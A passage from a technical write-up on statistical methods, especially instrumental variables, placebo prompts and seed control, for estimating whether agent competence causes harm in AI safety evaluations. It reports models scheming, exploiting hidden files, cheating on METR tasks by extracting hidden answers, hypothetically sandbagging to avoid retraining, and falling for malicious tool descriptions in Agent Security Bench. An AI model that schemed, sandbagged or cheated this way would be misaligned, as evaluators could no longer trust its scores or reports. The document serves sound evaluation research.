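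When Mouzouni told Claude Sonnet 4 to think step by step, none of about 50 runs counted as exploitation. This result only weakly supports the exclusion restriction. If the instruction had raised the true rate from 0% to 3%, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no exploitation in 50 runs. In the documentation example, a direct effect of 3 percentage points is enough to turn 0.05 into 0.20.

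In the same experiment, expert personas that described Claude as an elite or genius-level engineer led to exploitation in at most 2% of runs, about the same as the ordinary prompt. Prompts that gave it a security role, such as testing a system for weaknesses, led to exploitation in 8% to 10%. With 50 runs per prompt, this difference is only a few runs, but it is plausible because looking for weaknesses is part of a security tester's job. A persona that only praises the agent's ability may therefore be safer to use, but its first stage may be small. If praise raised the pass rate by 2 points, a direct effect of half a point on exploitation would bias the estimate by 25 points.

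**Tool access.** A new tool lets a model take new actions, so it can create opportunities for harm even when competence stays the same. Tools can also affect behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In the budget test, Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 59% of runs when its prompt included a passage from a commercial browser agent. The rate fell to 7% when the researchers removed a single file-editing tool, but rose to 63% when they removed all of its tools, so losing the means to scheme doesn't explain the drop. Two other models schemed less with tools than without them.

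An evaluator who used the editing tool as an instrument could get an impossible estimate. If the tool raised task success by 20 percentage points and scheming by 52, the ratio would be 2.6, which would mean that competence raises the probability of scheming by 260 percentage points.

Goal instructions are the hardest elicitation condition to defend because their purpose is to change what the agent tries to achieve. In *SchemeArena*, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs when they had only an ordinary task. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Adding pressure instead, such as a threat of termination, raised it by only 2 to 8 points. The ordinary task was the same throughout, so greater competence at it is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 40 points.

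The true effect of the goal is probably smaller than the measured effect. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in a trial that included both a goal and a hint. Removing the goal from a scenario selected this way will tend to lower the scheming rate, as it would for scenarios that evaluators rewrite until harm appears. The language model that judged the runs also raised many false alarms. In a comparison with human labels, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) were both 83%, and it missed no scheming. These figures are compatible only if it flagged every run in the comparison, so they give no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming.

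An instruction to pursue a goal could raise the harm score by changing how the judge labels a run, even if the agent's actions stay the same. The judge labelled a run as scheming if the agent pursued a misaligned goal and acted covertly, and reasoning about a long-term goal could satisfy the first requirement. An agent is more likely to mention such a goal if its prompt states one.

Mouzouni's largest effects came from changing the purpose of the task. When the prompt presented the task as a puzzle and suggested there might be hidden clues, Claude Sonnet 4's exploitation rate rose from at most 2% to 38–40%. A prompt about a security contest, in which players search for a hidden "flag", raised it to 32–34%. The programming tasks were so simple that a new framing could hardly have made the agent better at them, so nearly all of the increase probably came by a route other than capability. Mouzouni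 suggests that the puzzle framing makes searching for hidden files part of the task instead of a breach of the rules. The data also fit other explanations, such as the framing making the agent pay less attention to the rule.

The size of the effect also depended on how easy the weakness was to exploit. When a single command could reveal the secret, the puzzle framing raised exploitation from about 12% to 68%. When the agent had to find and interpret a configuration file, the rate rose only from 0% to 2%. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a prompt's direct effect in one environment and subtract it from the results in another.

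### Evaluation awareness as a second route

An elicitation condition may also make a run look more like a test. Suppose the clearer documentation seems artificial, so the agent recognises the test in 35% of runs instead of 20%, and recognising the test lowers the probability of harm by 20 percentage points. The documentation's direct effect on harm is then 0.15 × (−20) = −3 points. The evaluator would underestimate how much passing the checkpoint increases harm, estimating an effect of 0.20 when the true effect is 0.35.

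A change in awareness violates the exclusion restriction when the documentation causes it without changing the checkpoint result. If an agent instead recognises the test because it passed the checkpoint and then noticed something odd about the live system, its awareness is a step between competence and harm and belongs in b.

*Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, an unfinished write-up of tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, illustrates how strongly awareness can depend on the prompt. With a short prompt that told the model to proceed without hesitation, it voiced suspicion of a test in fewer than 1% of runs. With a longer prompt that cast it as an executive assistant at a startup, it did so in 42%. The experiment then added phrases that encouraged the model to act independently and think about the long term:

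| Prompt | Suspicion of a test | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3% | 78% |
| Short, with added phrases | 1% | 55% |
| Startup assistant | 42% | 40% |
| Startup assistant, with added phrases | 65% | 50% |

Voiced suspicion does not explain these results well. With the startup prompt, suspicion and misalignment rose together, although we would expect a suspicious model to behave better. With the short prompt, misalignment fell by 23 points while suspicion of a test stayed close to zero. The model sometimes suspected a jailbreak instead, but misalignment still fell from 77% to 59% in the runs where it did not.

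The added text also did several things at once. In the short prompt, it included instructions to ignore ethical considerations, which were absent from the startup prompt. In the startup prompt, it included a request for the model to analyse its situation, and according to the write-up, this is why suspicion rose from 42% to 65%. The request gave the model more opportunity to mention a suspicion, so part of the rise may reflect a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it recognised.

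### A prompt as a bundle of features

Evaluators randomise whole prompts, but they usually want to know the effect of one feature, such as the technical help a prompt contains. That feature varies along with the prompt's length, tone, implied permissions and other features. Statisticians who study how texts affect human readers have worked out which further assumptions are needed to separate one feature's effect from the rest.

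Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, give the example of a researcher who shows people randomly chosen biographies of political candidates to learn whether military service makes a candidate more popular. Random assignment identifies the effect of reading one biography instead of another. To attribute the difference to military service, the researcher needs a rule, h, that codes each text for the features that matter, and must assume "sufficiency":

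if h(T) = h(T′), then E[Y(T)] = E[Y(T′)].

Two texts with the same coded features must produce the same average response. Anything else in the texts that affects the response must be unrelated to the coded features. The assumption could fail if some biographies that mention military service also mention a dishonourable discharge, which the rule does not code for.

The researcher must also assume common support, meaning that every combination of coded features has some chance of appearing. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) also lists the requirement that no feature be completely predictable from the others (no perfect collinearity). If an evaluator codes prompts for technical help and for permission, some prompts must therefore offer only help, some only permission, some both and some neither.

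Mouzouni's puzzle prompt changed the agent's role from software engineer to puzzle-solver and also suggested that something was hidden, so its effect cannot be attributed to either change alone. When another prompt kept the software engineer role but mentioned hidden "easter eggs", exploitation rose to 22%, so the suggestion seems to matter even without the puzzle. But no prompt presented the task as a puzzle without that suggestion, so we cannot tell what effect the puzzle has by itself. Mouzouni acknowledges this and recommends testing the two parts separately.

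Using a language model to write the prompts does not solve the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generated texts while strengthening one feature in a model's internal activity, and they warn that related features tend to change too. Adjusting for those changes with a numerical summary of each text is difficult. If the summary is detailed, it also encodes whether the text has the feature of interest, which leaves no comparable texts without that feature. A crude summary misses some of the unwanted changes.

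Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, calculate how severe this trade-off can be. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when it uses the summary to tell which texts have the feature. For any α between 0 and 1/2, the share of texts whose chance of having the feature, given the summary, lies between α and 1 − α is at most

R/α.

If the best classifier makes mistakes on 1% of texts, at most 10% of texts have between a 10% and 90% chance of having the feature. For the rest, the summary almost determines whether the feature is present, so there is little to compare them with. Neubrander and colleagues recommend removing the words that define the feature before making the summary. This works well for positive sentiment in a review, which depends on words like "loved" and "hated". It would be harder for technical help, which can be spread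 over a whole page of documentation.

Evaluators have an advantage here because they write the prompts themselves. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) recommend deciding which parts of a text must stay the same and looking only for the effects of changing the rest. In their main example, a university instructor keeps the content of a course description and changes its style. An evaluator can instead change the technical content and keep the style, goals and permissions the same.

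### Matched placebo prompts

Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways to stop a change of wording from affecting other beliefs. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating the background details in both versions helped with beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not with others. The equivalent in an evaluation is to state the same permissions and goals in every prompt. Mouzouni's results suggest that these statements need to be specific, because the puzzle framing still had an effect even though every prompt included a general rule to respect access policies.

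The most broadly helpful approach was to build a chance event into the scenario, so that readers had less reason to connect the stated fact with anything else. For example, an evaluator might explain that the company sent the new documentation to randomly selected teams, which would give the agent less reason to interpret it as a sign of special permission. But mentioning random selection may also make the agent more likely to suspect an experiment.

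Another option is to compare the helpful text with a placebo, a text that resembles it but lacks the helpful information. In *Placebo Selection In Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez had one group read a placebo text while another read an argument about student loan forgiveness. For the documentation experiment, a placebo would match the clearer documentation in length, format, tone and rules, but would explain a part of the tool that the checkpoint does not use.

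Let g₀ be the placebo's direct effect on harm and p₀ its effect on the pass rate, both measured against the standard documentation. If passing has the same effect b in every run, comparing the clearer documentation with the placebo gives an estimate that converges to

b + (g − g₀)/(p − p₀).

Suppose again that the true effect is 0.05 and the clearer documentation has a direct effect of 3 points. This time, 2 of those points come from its official tone, which suggests that the agent has wide authority, and 1 comes from its mention of the harmful command. A placebo with the same tone also raises harm by 2 points and leaves the pass rate at 40%:

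| Documentation | Pass rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 10% |
| Placebo | 40% | 12% |
| Clearer | 60% | 14% |

Comparing the clearer documentation with the placebo gives (0.14 − 0.12)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10. This estimate is closer to the truth than 0.20 but still too high, because the placebo does not mention the command.

A badly matched placebo can make the estimate worse. If the placebo looked out of place and made agents suspect a test, it might lower harm by 2 points, and the estimate would be 0.05 + (3 + 2)/20 = 0.30. If it accidentally helped agents pass the checkpoint, the gap in pass rates would shrink, which would magnify any remaining direct effect. Evaluators can write several placebos and report how much the estimate varies between them.

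Two of Mouzouni's prompts are nearly a matched pair. One told the agent to start by listing every file on the system, and the other told it always to check for hidden files. Both can lead the agent to the hidden file, but only the second implies that hidden files are relevant to its job. Claude exploited the weakness in 0% of runs with the first prompt and 18% with the second. The difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested, but it suggests that finding the file was not enough to make Claude exploit the weakness.

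A placebo cannot remove a route to harm that comes from the help itself. If an agent needs the same knowledge to set up a tool and to misuse it, a placebo that leaves out the misuse also leaves out the help. The evaluator then has to choose a different checkpoint or harmful action, so that the hint can help the agent reach the checkpoint without explaining the harmful action.

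## Which other assumptions can prompts and random seeds break?

An evaluator could run each task under several random seeds and check whether the runs that went well also did more harm. Seeds are easy to change, and unlike prompts, they contain no text that could mention a harmful option or imply permission. But an instrument has to do more than vary at random, and seeds usually fail the other requirements.

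### Sampling, environment and training seeds

The sampling seed controls the random sampling of the model's outputs. An environment seed determines chance events in the test, such as the order of messages in an inbox. A training seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so changing it produces a different model.

A sampling seed breaks the relevance assumption because no seed makes a model more competent across tasks. A seed always produces the same random numbers, but the model uses them for different choices on each task, so a seed that leads to a good first step on one task may lead to a bad one on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent set-ups ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. Within a set-up, the best and worst success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and the standard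 deviation across runs was at most 1.8 points. If luck were independent between tasks, the standard deviation could be as high as 2.2 points, so the results give no sign that some runs were lucky across all tasks.

A sampling seed fails exclusion too, because the same random numbers also help determine whether the agent does harm. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task usually diverge within the first 1% of the text. In one pair, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (small pieces of text). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They looked in different places, and only one fixed the bug. This happened with the sampling randomness set to zero, where small differences in the computation still affect the output. If a change this small can determine whether an agent fixes a bug, it can also determine whether the agent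 notices an opportunity for harm.

An evaluator could use one seed up to the checkpoint and a fresh one afterwards. The first seed would then affect harm only through what the agent had done and written by the checkpoint. But that record contains more than whether the agent passed, and might include a plan to look at other teams' settings. The first seed would also still have no consistent effect on competence.

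Training seeds can cause a similar problem by changing the model itself. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained tax policies for a simulated economy of 100 households. The policies appeared to settle into a few distinct types, depending on the seed. A training seed can therefore change what a system tends to do as well as how well it does it. Each new seed also requires another round of training.

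### How a hash seed changed security results

Some environment seeds affect harm but have no plausible effect on competence. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports one in Agent Security Bench, a test of how well agents resist attacks. Each of its 400 cases gives an agent two ordinary tools and one attacker's tool, whose description contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

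The benchmark's software stores the tool names in a Python "set", which has no fixed order. The order the agent sees depends on the hash seed, a number Python normally picks at random each time the program starts. Changing this seed from 0 to 1 changed between 7 and 59 of the 400 verdicts for each of the seven agents. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server changed none.

The seed affected verdicts only by changing the tool order. Bounite and Iklassov compared the same case under two seeds 20,770 times. In 5,439 of these comparisons, both seeds happened to produce the same order, and the verdict never differed. Most of the changes cancelled out in the overall attack rate, because some attacks began to succeed while others began to fail. For the most affected agent, Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed altered up to 17% of verdicts but moved the attack rate by at most 5 percentage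 points.

Sorting the tools alphabetically would make the results repeatable but could bias them. The attackers' tools all have names such as "DiagnosisManipulation", while the ordinary tools have lower-case names. Computers usually sort capitals first, so the attacker's tool goes to the top of the list. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 48.2% of cases with the sorted list and 29.5% with the same list reversed.

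Bounite and Iklassov fix this by giving each case its own tool order, calculated from the tools and a random key that the evaluator draws and records. With this method, changing the hash seed from 0 to 1 changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still changes verdicts, because the agent has to see the tools in some order, but an evaluator can average over several keys. Llama-3.1-8B's average attack rate over twelve keys was 38.1%.

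An evaluator who ignores the hash seed could mistake its effect for a prompt's effect. Suppose all the runs with clearer documentation share one Python process and all the runs with standard documentation share another. The two groups then have different hash seeds, and tool order alone could cause a 5-point difference in harm, which is larger than the documentation's whole effect of 4 points in the earlier example.

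The evidence is weaker for commercial models. When Bounite and Iklassov repeated identical runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon through Google's servers, 13.8% and 8.1% of verdicts changed, respectively, so they could not isolate the effect of the hash seed.

### What seeds are good for

Seeds help evaluators repeat an experiment and measure how much its results vary. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement on their benchmark takes about 9 complete runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

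Seeds can also make a comparison more precise. The evaluator runs each seed once with the hint and once without it, and averages the differences. Pairing does not change the expected difference, but it changes the variance:

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) × Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Here n is the number of seeds, and Cov(Y₁, Y₀) measures how much the harm scores with and without the hint rise and fall together from seed to seed. In the documentation example, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores would reduce the standard error of the rise in harm from 1.45 points to about 1.03, nearly the same reduction as doubling the number of runs. A negative correlation would make the standard error larger than it would be with independent seeds.

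Pairing runs helps more when the runs stay similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave different models the same random numbers and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on standard tests. They expect the largest gains when the models are similar. Sharing sampling seeds is less promising for long agent runs, because two runs that diverge in their first few words soon use the same random numbers for unrelated choices.

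Environment seeds can stay useful for longer because they fix facts about the test. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. They gave defended and undefended agents the same eight keys, so that both saw the tools in the same order. In two earlier comparisons, each with a single hash seed, the attack rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 4.5 and 1.8 points lower with the defence. With matched keys, it was lower under every key, by 4.8 points on average, which is unlikely to be chance.

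### How evaluators can undo random assignment

Random assignment no longer guarantees comparable groups if the evaluator discards some runs because of what happened in them.

Discarding refusals can make passing appear to cause harm when it doesn't. Suppose the clearer documentation has no effect on harm, which occurs in 100 of 1,000 runs in each group, but makes more agents refuse to touch the live system. There are 50 refusals with the standard documentation and 250 with the clearer version, all in runs that would have ended harmlessly. Without the refusals, the harm rates are 100/950 = 10.5% with the standard documentation and 100/750 = 13.3% with the clearer version. If the pass rates are still 40% and 60%, the estimated effect of passing is 0.028/0.20 = 0.14, although the true effect is zero.

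Discarding runs in which the agent called no tools could have reversed one of Bounite and Iklassov's results. A defence that puts markers around the user's task reduced successful attacks on Qwen3.5-9B by about 8 points. It also reduced the share of runs with a tool call from 80.8% to 44.2%. Among those runs, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the defence (26.0%) than without it (24.5%). Both results are correct, but only the 8-point fall compares groups formed by chance, because the defence partly determined which runs included a tool call.

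Crashes are harder to handle because a crashed run has no true score. Agent Security Bench counts crashes as failed attacks, so four sets of runs in which the server rejected every request received an attack rate of 0%. With the same defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the server rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. The defence appears to make no difference if we count the rejected cases as failed attacks, but it raises the attack rate from 30.3% to 35.6% if we keep only the 320 cases that worked in every run.

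The second comparison is better, but it covers only those 320 cases. In one set of defended runs, 120 attacks succeeded among 329 working cases, and the other 71 cases crashed. The attack success rate over all 400 cases could be from 30.0%, if all 71 attacks would have failed, to 47.8%, if all would have succeeded.

Replacing failed runs can cause the same bias. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without "Skills", packages of instructions and other material that an agent can consult. It counted a run that timed out as a failure only if there was no properly completed run to replace it. This is reasonable if a slow server caused the timeout. But if the instructions caused it by sending the agent down a long and difficult route, replacing the run hides that effect. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance to rerun only after specified errors that the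 prompt could not have caused.

**Searching for a better prompt.** Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) added a few instructions to a standard prompt, and Qwen3-4B improved about as much as it might from further training. Evaluators therefore have good reason to search for a hint with a strong first stage, but they should not estimate the effect from the runs they used in the search.

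If an evaluator tries 20 hints in 50 runs each and none affects the 40% pass rate, the best hint will still typically have a pass rate of about 53% by luck. Its extra passes come from easier tasks and lucky seeds, so the estimate would tend towards the confounded comparison between passing and failing runs, as it does with a weak instrument. Choosing hints by how much harm they produce would add the problem of circular analysis. The evaluator can avoid both problems by choosing the hint first and then randomising it in new runs.

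A search that continues during the experiment can also confound the hint with time. If the evaluator gives a promising hint to more and more runs and the provider updates the model halfway through, most runs with the hint will use the new version. Comparing only runs from the same period solves this.

**Shared state.** Runs can also affect one another. If an agent with the hint switches off a safety check on a system that all runs share, the next agent may do harm because the check is off, even if it never saw the hint. This raises the harm rate without the hint and makes the hint's effect look smaller than it is. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose results appear below, prevented this by starting every run in a fresh environment.

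Runs that each start in a fresh environment can still share a seed or a server. In Agent Security Bench, one hash seed sets the tool order for all 400 cases, and the variance in attack rate between seeds was 1.7 times what it would be if the cases were independent. When the tools were shuffled separately for each case, the ratio was 0.9. In another test, 116 of 397 verdicts differed between two servers running the same model with the same settings and seed. If all the runs with the hint went to one server and all the runs without it to another, no number of runs could separate the hint's effect from the server's. Randomising the hint within each server avoids this.

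### When a hint helps some runs and hurts others

Monotonicity requires that the hint never causes failure in a run that would otherwise have passed. Results for Skills, which resemble the clearer documentation, suggest that this assumption often fails. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Skills on 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and harness. The average pass rate rose for all nine combinations, by between 4.6 and 19.5 points, but on 32 tasks the same Skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

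On a task about scheduling exams, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in one harness passed all three runs without Skills and timed out in all three with them. The Skills recommended integer programming, which the model struggled to implement. One of its successful runs without Skills had used a simpler search. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same Skills and harness, but in one run it abandoned the recommended method for a simpler one.

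Some of these reversals are probably chance, because Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only three times. If an agent passes a task half the time whatever its instructions, it will go from three passes to none in one comparison out of 64 on average, and the study made 783 comparisons. The details of the timeouts are better evidence than the counts alone that the exam Skills harmed performance.

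Other studies also found that effects vary between tasks. *SkillJuror* (2026) compared two ways of organising the same guidance. The second raised the average pass rate from 42.0% to 46.1%, but it did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and the same on 44. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), guidance raised scores by 3.6 points on tasks of medium difficulty and lowered them by 0.5 on tasks that agents could already do almost perfectly. The score on one task fell from 100% to 80%. That study ran each condition once, so its average for easy tasks is weak evidence. A drop is plausible, though, because an agent that already passes has little to gain from guidance and can still be distracted by it.

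If a hint helps on hard tasks and hurts on easy ones, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose half the runs are on hard tasks and half on easy ones:

| Tasks | Hint's effect on pass rate | Effect of passing on harm | Hint's effect on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | +30 points | +5 points | +1.5 points |
| Easy | −10 points | +40 points | −4 points |
| All | +10 points | | −1.25 points |

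Passing might increase harm more on easy tasks because the agent has more time left to explore the live system. In every run whose result the hint changes, passing makes harm more likely. Yet the estimate is −1.25/10 = −0.125, which suggests that competence reduces the probability of harm by 12.5 percentage points. The estimate is negative because the hint makes agents fail on easy tasks, and the resulting fall in harm outweighs the rise on other tasks. The calculation attributes that fall to the overall rise in passes.

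Analysing the two kinds of task separately gives the right answers, 1.5/30 = 0.05 for hard tasks and −4/−10 = 0.40 for easy ones. The evaluator has to sort the tasks before the experiment, for example by their pass rates in earlier runs. This works only if the hint's effect has a consistent direction within each group. A hint could help in some runs of a single task and hurt in others, and the task's pass rate would show only the net effect.

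### When a model hides what it can do

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, lowers a model's competence score without changing what the model can do when it tries. The model can still use the hidden ability to cause harm.

Suppose the clearer documentation teaches the agent to set up the tool in another 200 of 1,000 runs, but it fails the checkpoint on purpose in 50 of them. The measured pass rate rises by 15 percentage points instead of 20. If harm still rises by 4 points, the estimate is 0.04/0.15 ≈ 0.27 instead of 0.20.

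A prompt can also change how much a model sandbags. Suppose an agent deliberately scores low to avoid retraining, and the evaluator promises that nobody will use the results for training. The pass rate rises from 40% to 60% because the agent hides less of its ability. Harm stays at 10%, so the evaluator concludes that competence has no effect on harm, even though the agent's competence didn't change.

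In comparisons between models, sandbagging could hide a relation between capability and deception. If the models most inclined to deceive also hide their abilities, they will appear less capable than they are.

### When cheating raises the capability score

Cheating on a test can be the harmful behaviour an evaluator wants to explain. If cheating also raises the capability score, the harmful behaviour causes measured capability instead of the other way round.

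METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, judged by how long those tasks take a skilled human. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a forbidden strategy. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

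| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours, but the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs where it cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Such tasks were already scarce. When METR (2026) introduced this version of its test in January, it expected only 31 of the 228 tasks to take a human at least eight hours. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR believes the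 model is not far ahead of its competitors.

METR also believes that the wording of prompts can affect how often models cheat. A prompt could therefore raise the capability score by causing more cheating. Suppose a prompt that urges persistence raises cheating from 5% to 15% of runs. Half of the additional cheats occur in runs that would have succeeded honestly and half in runs that would have failed:

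| | Cheats | Succeeds honestly | Fails honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Persistent prompt | 15% | 35% | 50% |

If cheating counts as success, the success rate rises from 45% to 50%, and the estimated effect of competence on cheating is 10/5 = 2. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 40% to 35%, and the estimate is 10/(−5) = −2. Both estimates are outside the possible range of −1 to 1. The prompt did not make the agent more able, and the sign of the estimate depends only on how cheating is scored.

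To avoid this, evaluators should measure competence before the agent has a chance to do harm, as in the documentation experiment. The practice environment also has to be hard to cheat in, or the agent could again raise its score by misbehaving.

An evaluator could also measure the hint's effect on pass rates in separate tasks with no opportunity for harm, and its effect on harm in the tasks of interest. The instrumental variable ratio is calculated only from average competence and average harm with and without the hint, so the two averages can come from different runs. This method, called two-sample instrumental variables, assumes that the hint improves competence equally in both sets of tasks. If the hint raises the pass rate by 20 points in the separate tasks but raises competence by only 10 points in the tasks of interest, the estimated effect of competence on harm will be half its true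 size.

### Random errors in the scores

Even a score that nobody manipulates contains errors, and these affect ordinary and instrumental estimates differently. If a graded score equals true competence plus a random error, the slope of an ordinary regression converges to

(slope without error) × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(e)),

where Var(C) is the variance of true competence and Var(e) the variance of the error. If half the variance in the scores is error, the slope is half as large. The instrumental variable estimate does not shrink. The errors have the same average with and without the hint, so they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's. They only make the estimate less precise.

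This no longer holds when competence is pass or fail. The error then depends on the true result, because a pass can only be misrecorded as a fail and a fail only as a pass. Suppose the checkpoint records the wrong result in a random 10% of runs. In the documentation example, the recorded pass rates become 42% and 58% instead of 40% and 60%. These errors raise the instrumental estimate from 0.20 to 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, but shrink the ordinary gap in harm between passing and failing runs from 12 points to 9.6.

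Whether luck counts as an error depends on the estimand. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so a single pass or fail is a poor measure of what that agent can generally do. But if the estimand is competence in a particular run, a lucky pass is not an error, because the agent set up the tool in that run and could go on to use it.

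Errors in the harm score can also bias the estimate. If the judge mislabels a random 10% of runs, the measured rise in harm falls from 4 points to 3.2, and the estimated effect of passing falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Errors that depend on the hint can bias the estimate in either direction. Hiding the hint from the judge may not prevent these errors, because the hint can change how the agent describes its actions, and the judge reads those descriptions.

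## What happens when many randomised conditions are used together as instruments?

A single hint may change competence too little to give a precise estimate, but many evaluations vary many factors. *Propensity Inference* randomised 12, which make 4,096 conditions even with two settings each. The evaluator assigns these conditions at random, and each may shift run-level competence, so each could serve as an instrument. Conditions that are too weak alone might give a precise estimate together, and the evaluator may already have the data from earlier experiments.

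When the instruments are randomised conditions, the first stage of two-stage least squares predicts each run's competence to be the average competence in its condition. The second stage regresses harm on these averages. If every condition has the same number of runs, this is equivalent to plotting average harm against average competence, with one point per condition, and fitting a line. The slope is the estimated effect of competence on harm.

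### Why more conditions do not remove the bias

The averages are still partly due to chance. If the 50 runs in one condition happen to include more easy tasks than usual, agents in those runs pass more often and have more time left to explore the live system and do harm. The condition's point moves up on both axes, although the condition itself did nothing. Across many conditions, these chance differences make the line slope upwards.

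To calculate the size of this bias, write the competence and harm of a run as

C = m + e and Y = bC + v.

Here m is the true average competence in the run's condition, e is how far this run departs from it, b is the effect of competence on harm, and v is everything else that affects harm in the run. Let t be the variance of m between conditions, s the variance of e, and r the covariance of e and v. Confounders such as task difficulty affect both e and v, so r is not zero.

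Averaging over the n runs in a condition divides s and r by n but leaves t unchanged. As the number of conditions grows, the slope therefore converges to

b + (r/n)/(t + s/n).

Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, derive an equivalent formula for internet companies, which run thousands of small experiments on their users. The number of conditions does not appear in it. With r = 0.5, s = 1, t = 0.02 and no true effect of competence on harm (b = 0), the results are:

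| Runs per condition | Estimate (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 |

With one run per condition, each condition's average is a single run, so the estimate is the same as the ordinary regression's. With 50 runs per condition, about half of the confounding remains.

Adding conditions without increasing the number of runs in each one narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer. If the harm scores also have a variance of 1, an experiment with 500 conditions of 50 runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.31. With 5,000 conditions of 50 runs, the interval narrows to about 0.23 to 0.27. An evaluator with 25,000 runs would do better to divide them into 25 conditions of 1,000. The interval would be wider, from about −0.06 to 0.11, but would contain the true value of zero.

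The bias also equals (r/s)/F, where F = 1 + nt/s is roughly the expected first-stage F statistic. F is 2 with 50 runs per condition and 21 with 1,000. To reduce the bias to a tenth of the ordinary regression's, the evaluator needs an F of about 10.

In a factorial design, the evaluator can often raise F without new runs by using the individual factors, rather than their combinations, as instruments. Suppose 40,960 runs cover 4,096 combinations of 12 factors, with 10 runs per combination. With one instrument per combination, the estimate in the example would be 0.42. If the factors' effects on competence add up, 12 instruments capture the same differences in competence, each using all of the runs, and the estimate falls to about 0.007. If the factors interact, the 12 instruments miss some of these differences and are weaker, but they remain valid.

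### Keeping only the strong conditions

Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias by removing conditions that seem to have no effect. For each condition, they calculate a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would move the average at least as far from its usual level as the condition did. They choose a threshold, set the measured effect of every condition with a higher p-value to zero, and fit the line to the rest. This is a form of regularisation, which usually reduces noise but adds some bias, though here it has the opposite effect.

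It works when a few conditions have much larger effects than the others. Suppose that 90% of the conditions in the example do nothing and the other 10% have effects with a variance of 0.2, so that the overall variance is still 0.02. With 50 runs per condition and no true effect of competence on harm, the estimates are:

| Conditions kept | Share of all conditions | Estimate (true effect: 0) |
|---|---|---|
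| All | 100% | 0.25 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 10% | 0.13 |
| p-value below 0.001 | 3% | 0.05 |

Some bias remains however strict the threshold is, because luck still affects the averages of strong conditions and occasionally makes a useless condition look strong. If the conditions' effects all came from a single bell curve instead, the threshold would not help, and the estimate would stay at 0.25. The method therefore works only if the distribution of effects has "fat tails", meaning more extreme effects than a bell curve would produce.

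A stricter threshold also leaves fewer conditions, so the evaluator has to balance bias against noise. Ordinary cross-validation, which picks the setting that best predicts data left out of the fitting, gives bad advice here. Confounded differences in competence really do help to predict harm, so it favours keeping nearly every condition. Peysakhovich and Eckles propose a different version:

1. Split the runs of each condition at random into two halves.
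2. Estimate the effect of competence from the first half under several thresholds.
3. Use each estimate, with the competence averages from the first half, to predict average harm in the second half.
4. Choose the threshold with the smallest squared error.

A condition has the same effect on both halves of its runs, but the chance variation in each half is independent. An estimate that relies on chance variation in the first half will therefore predict the second half badly.

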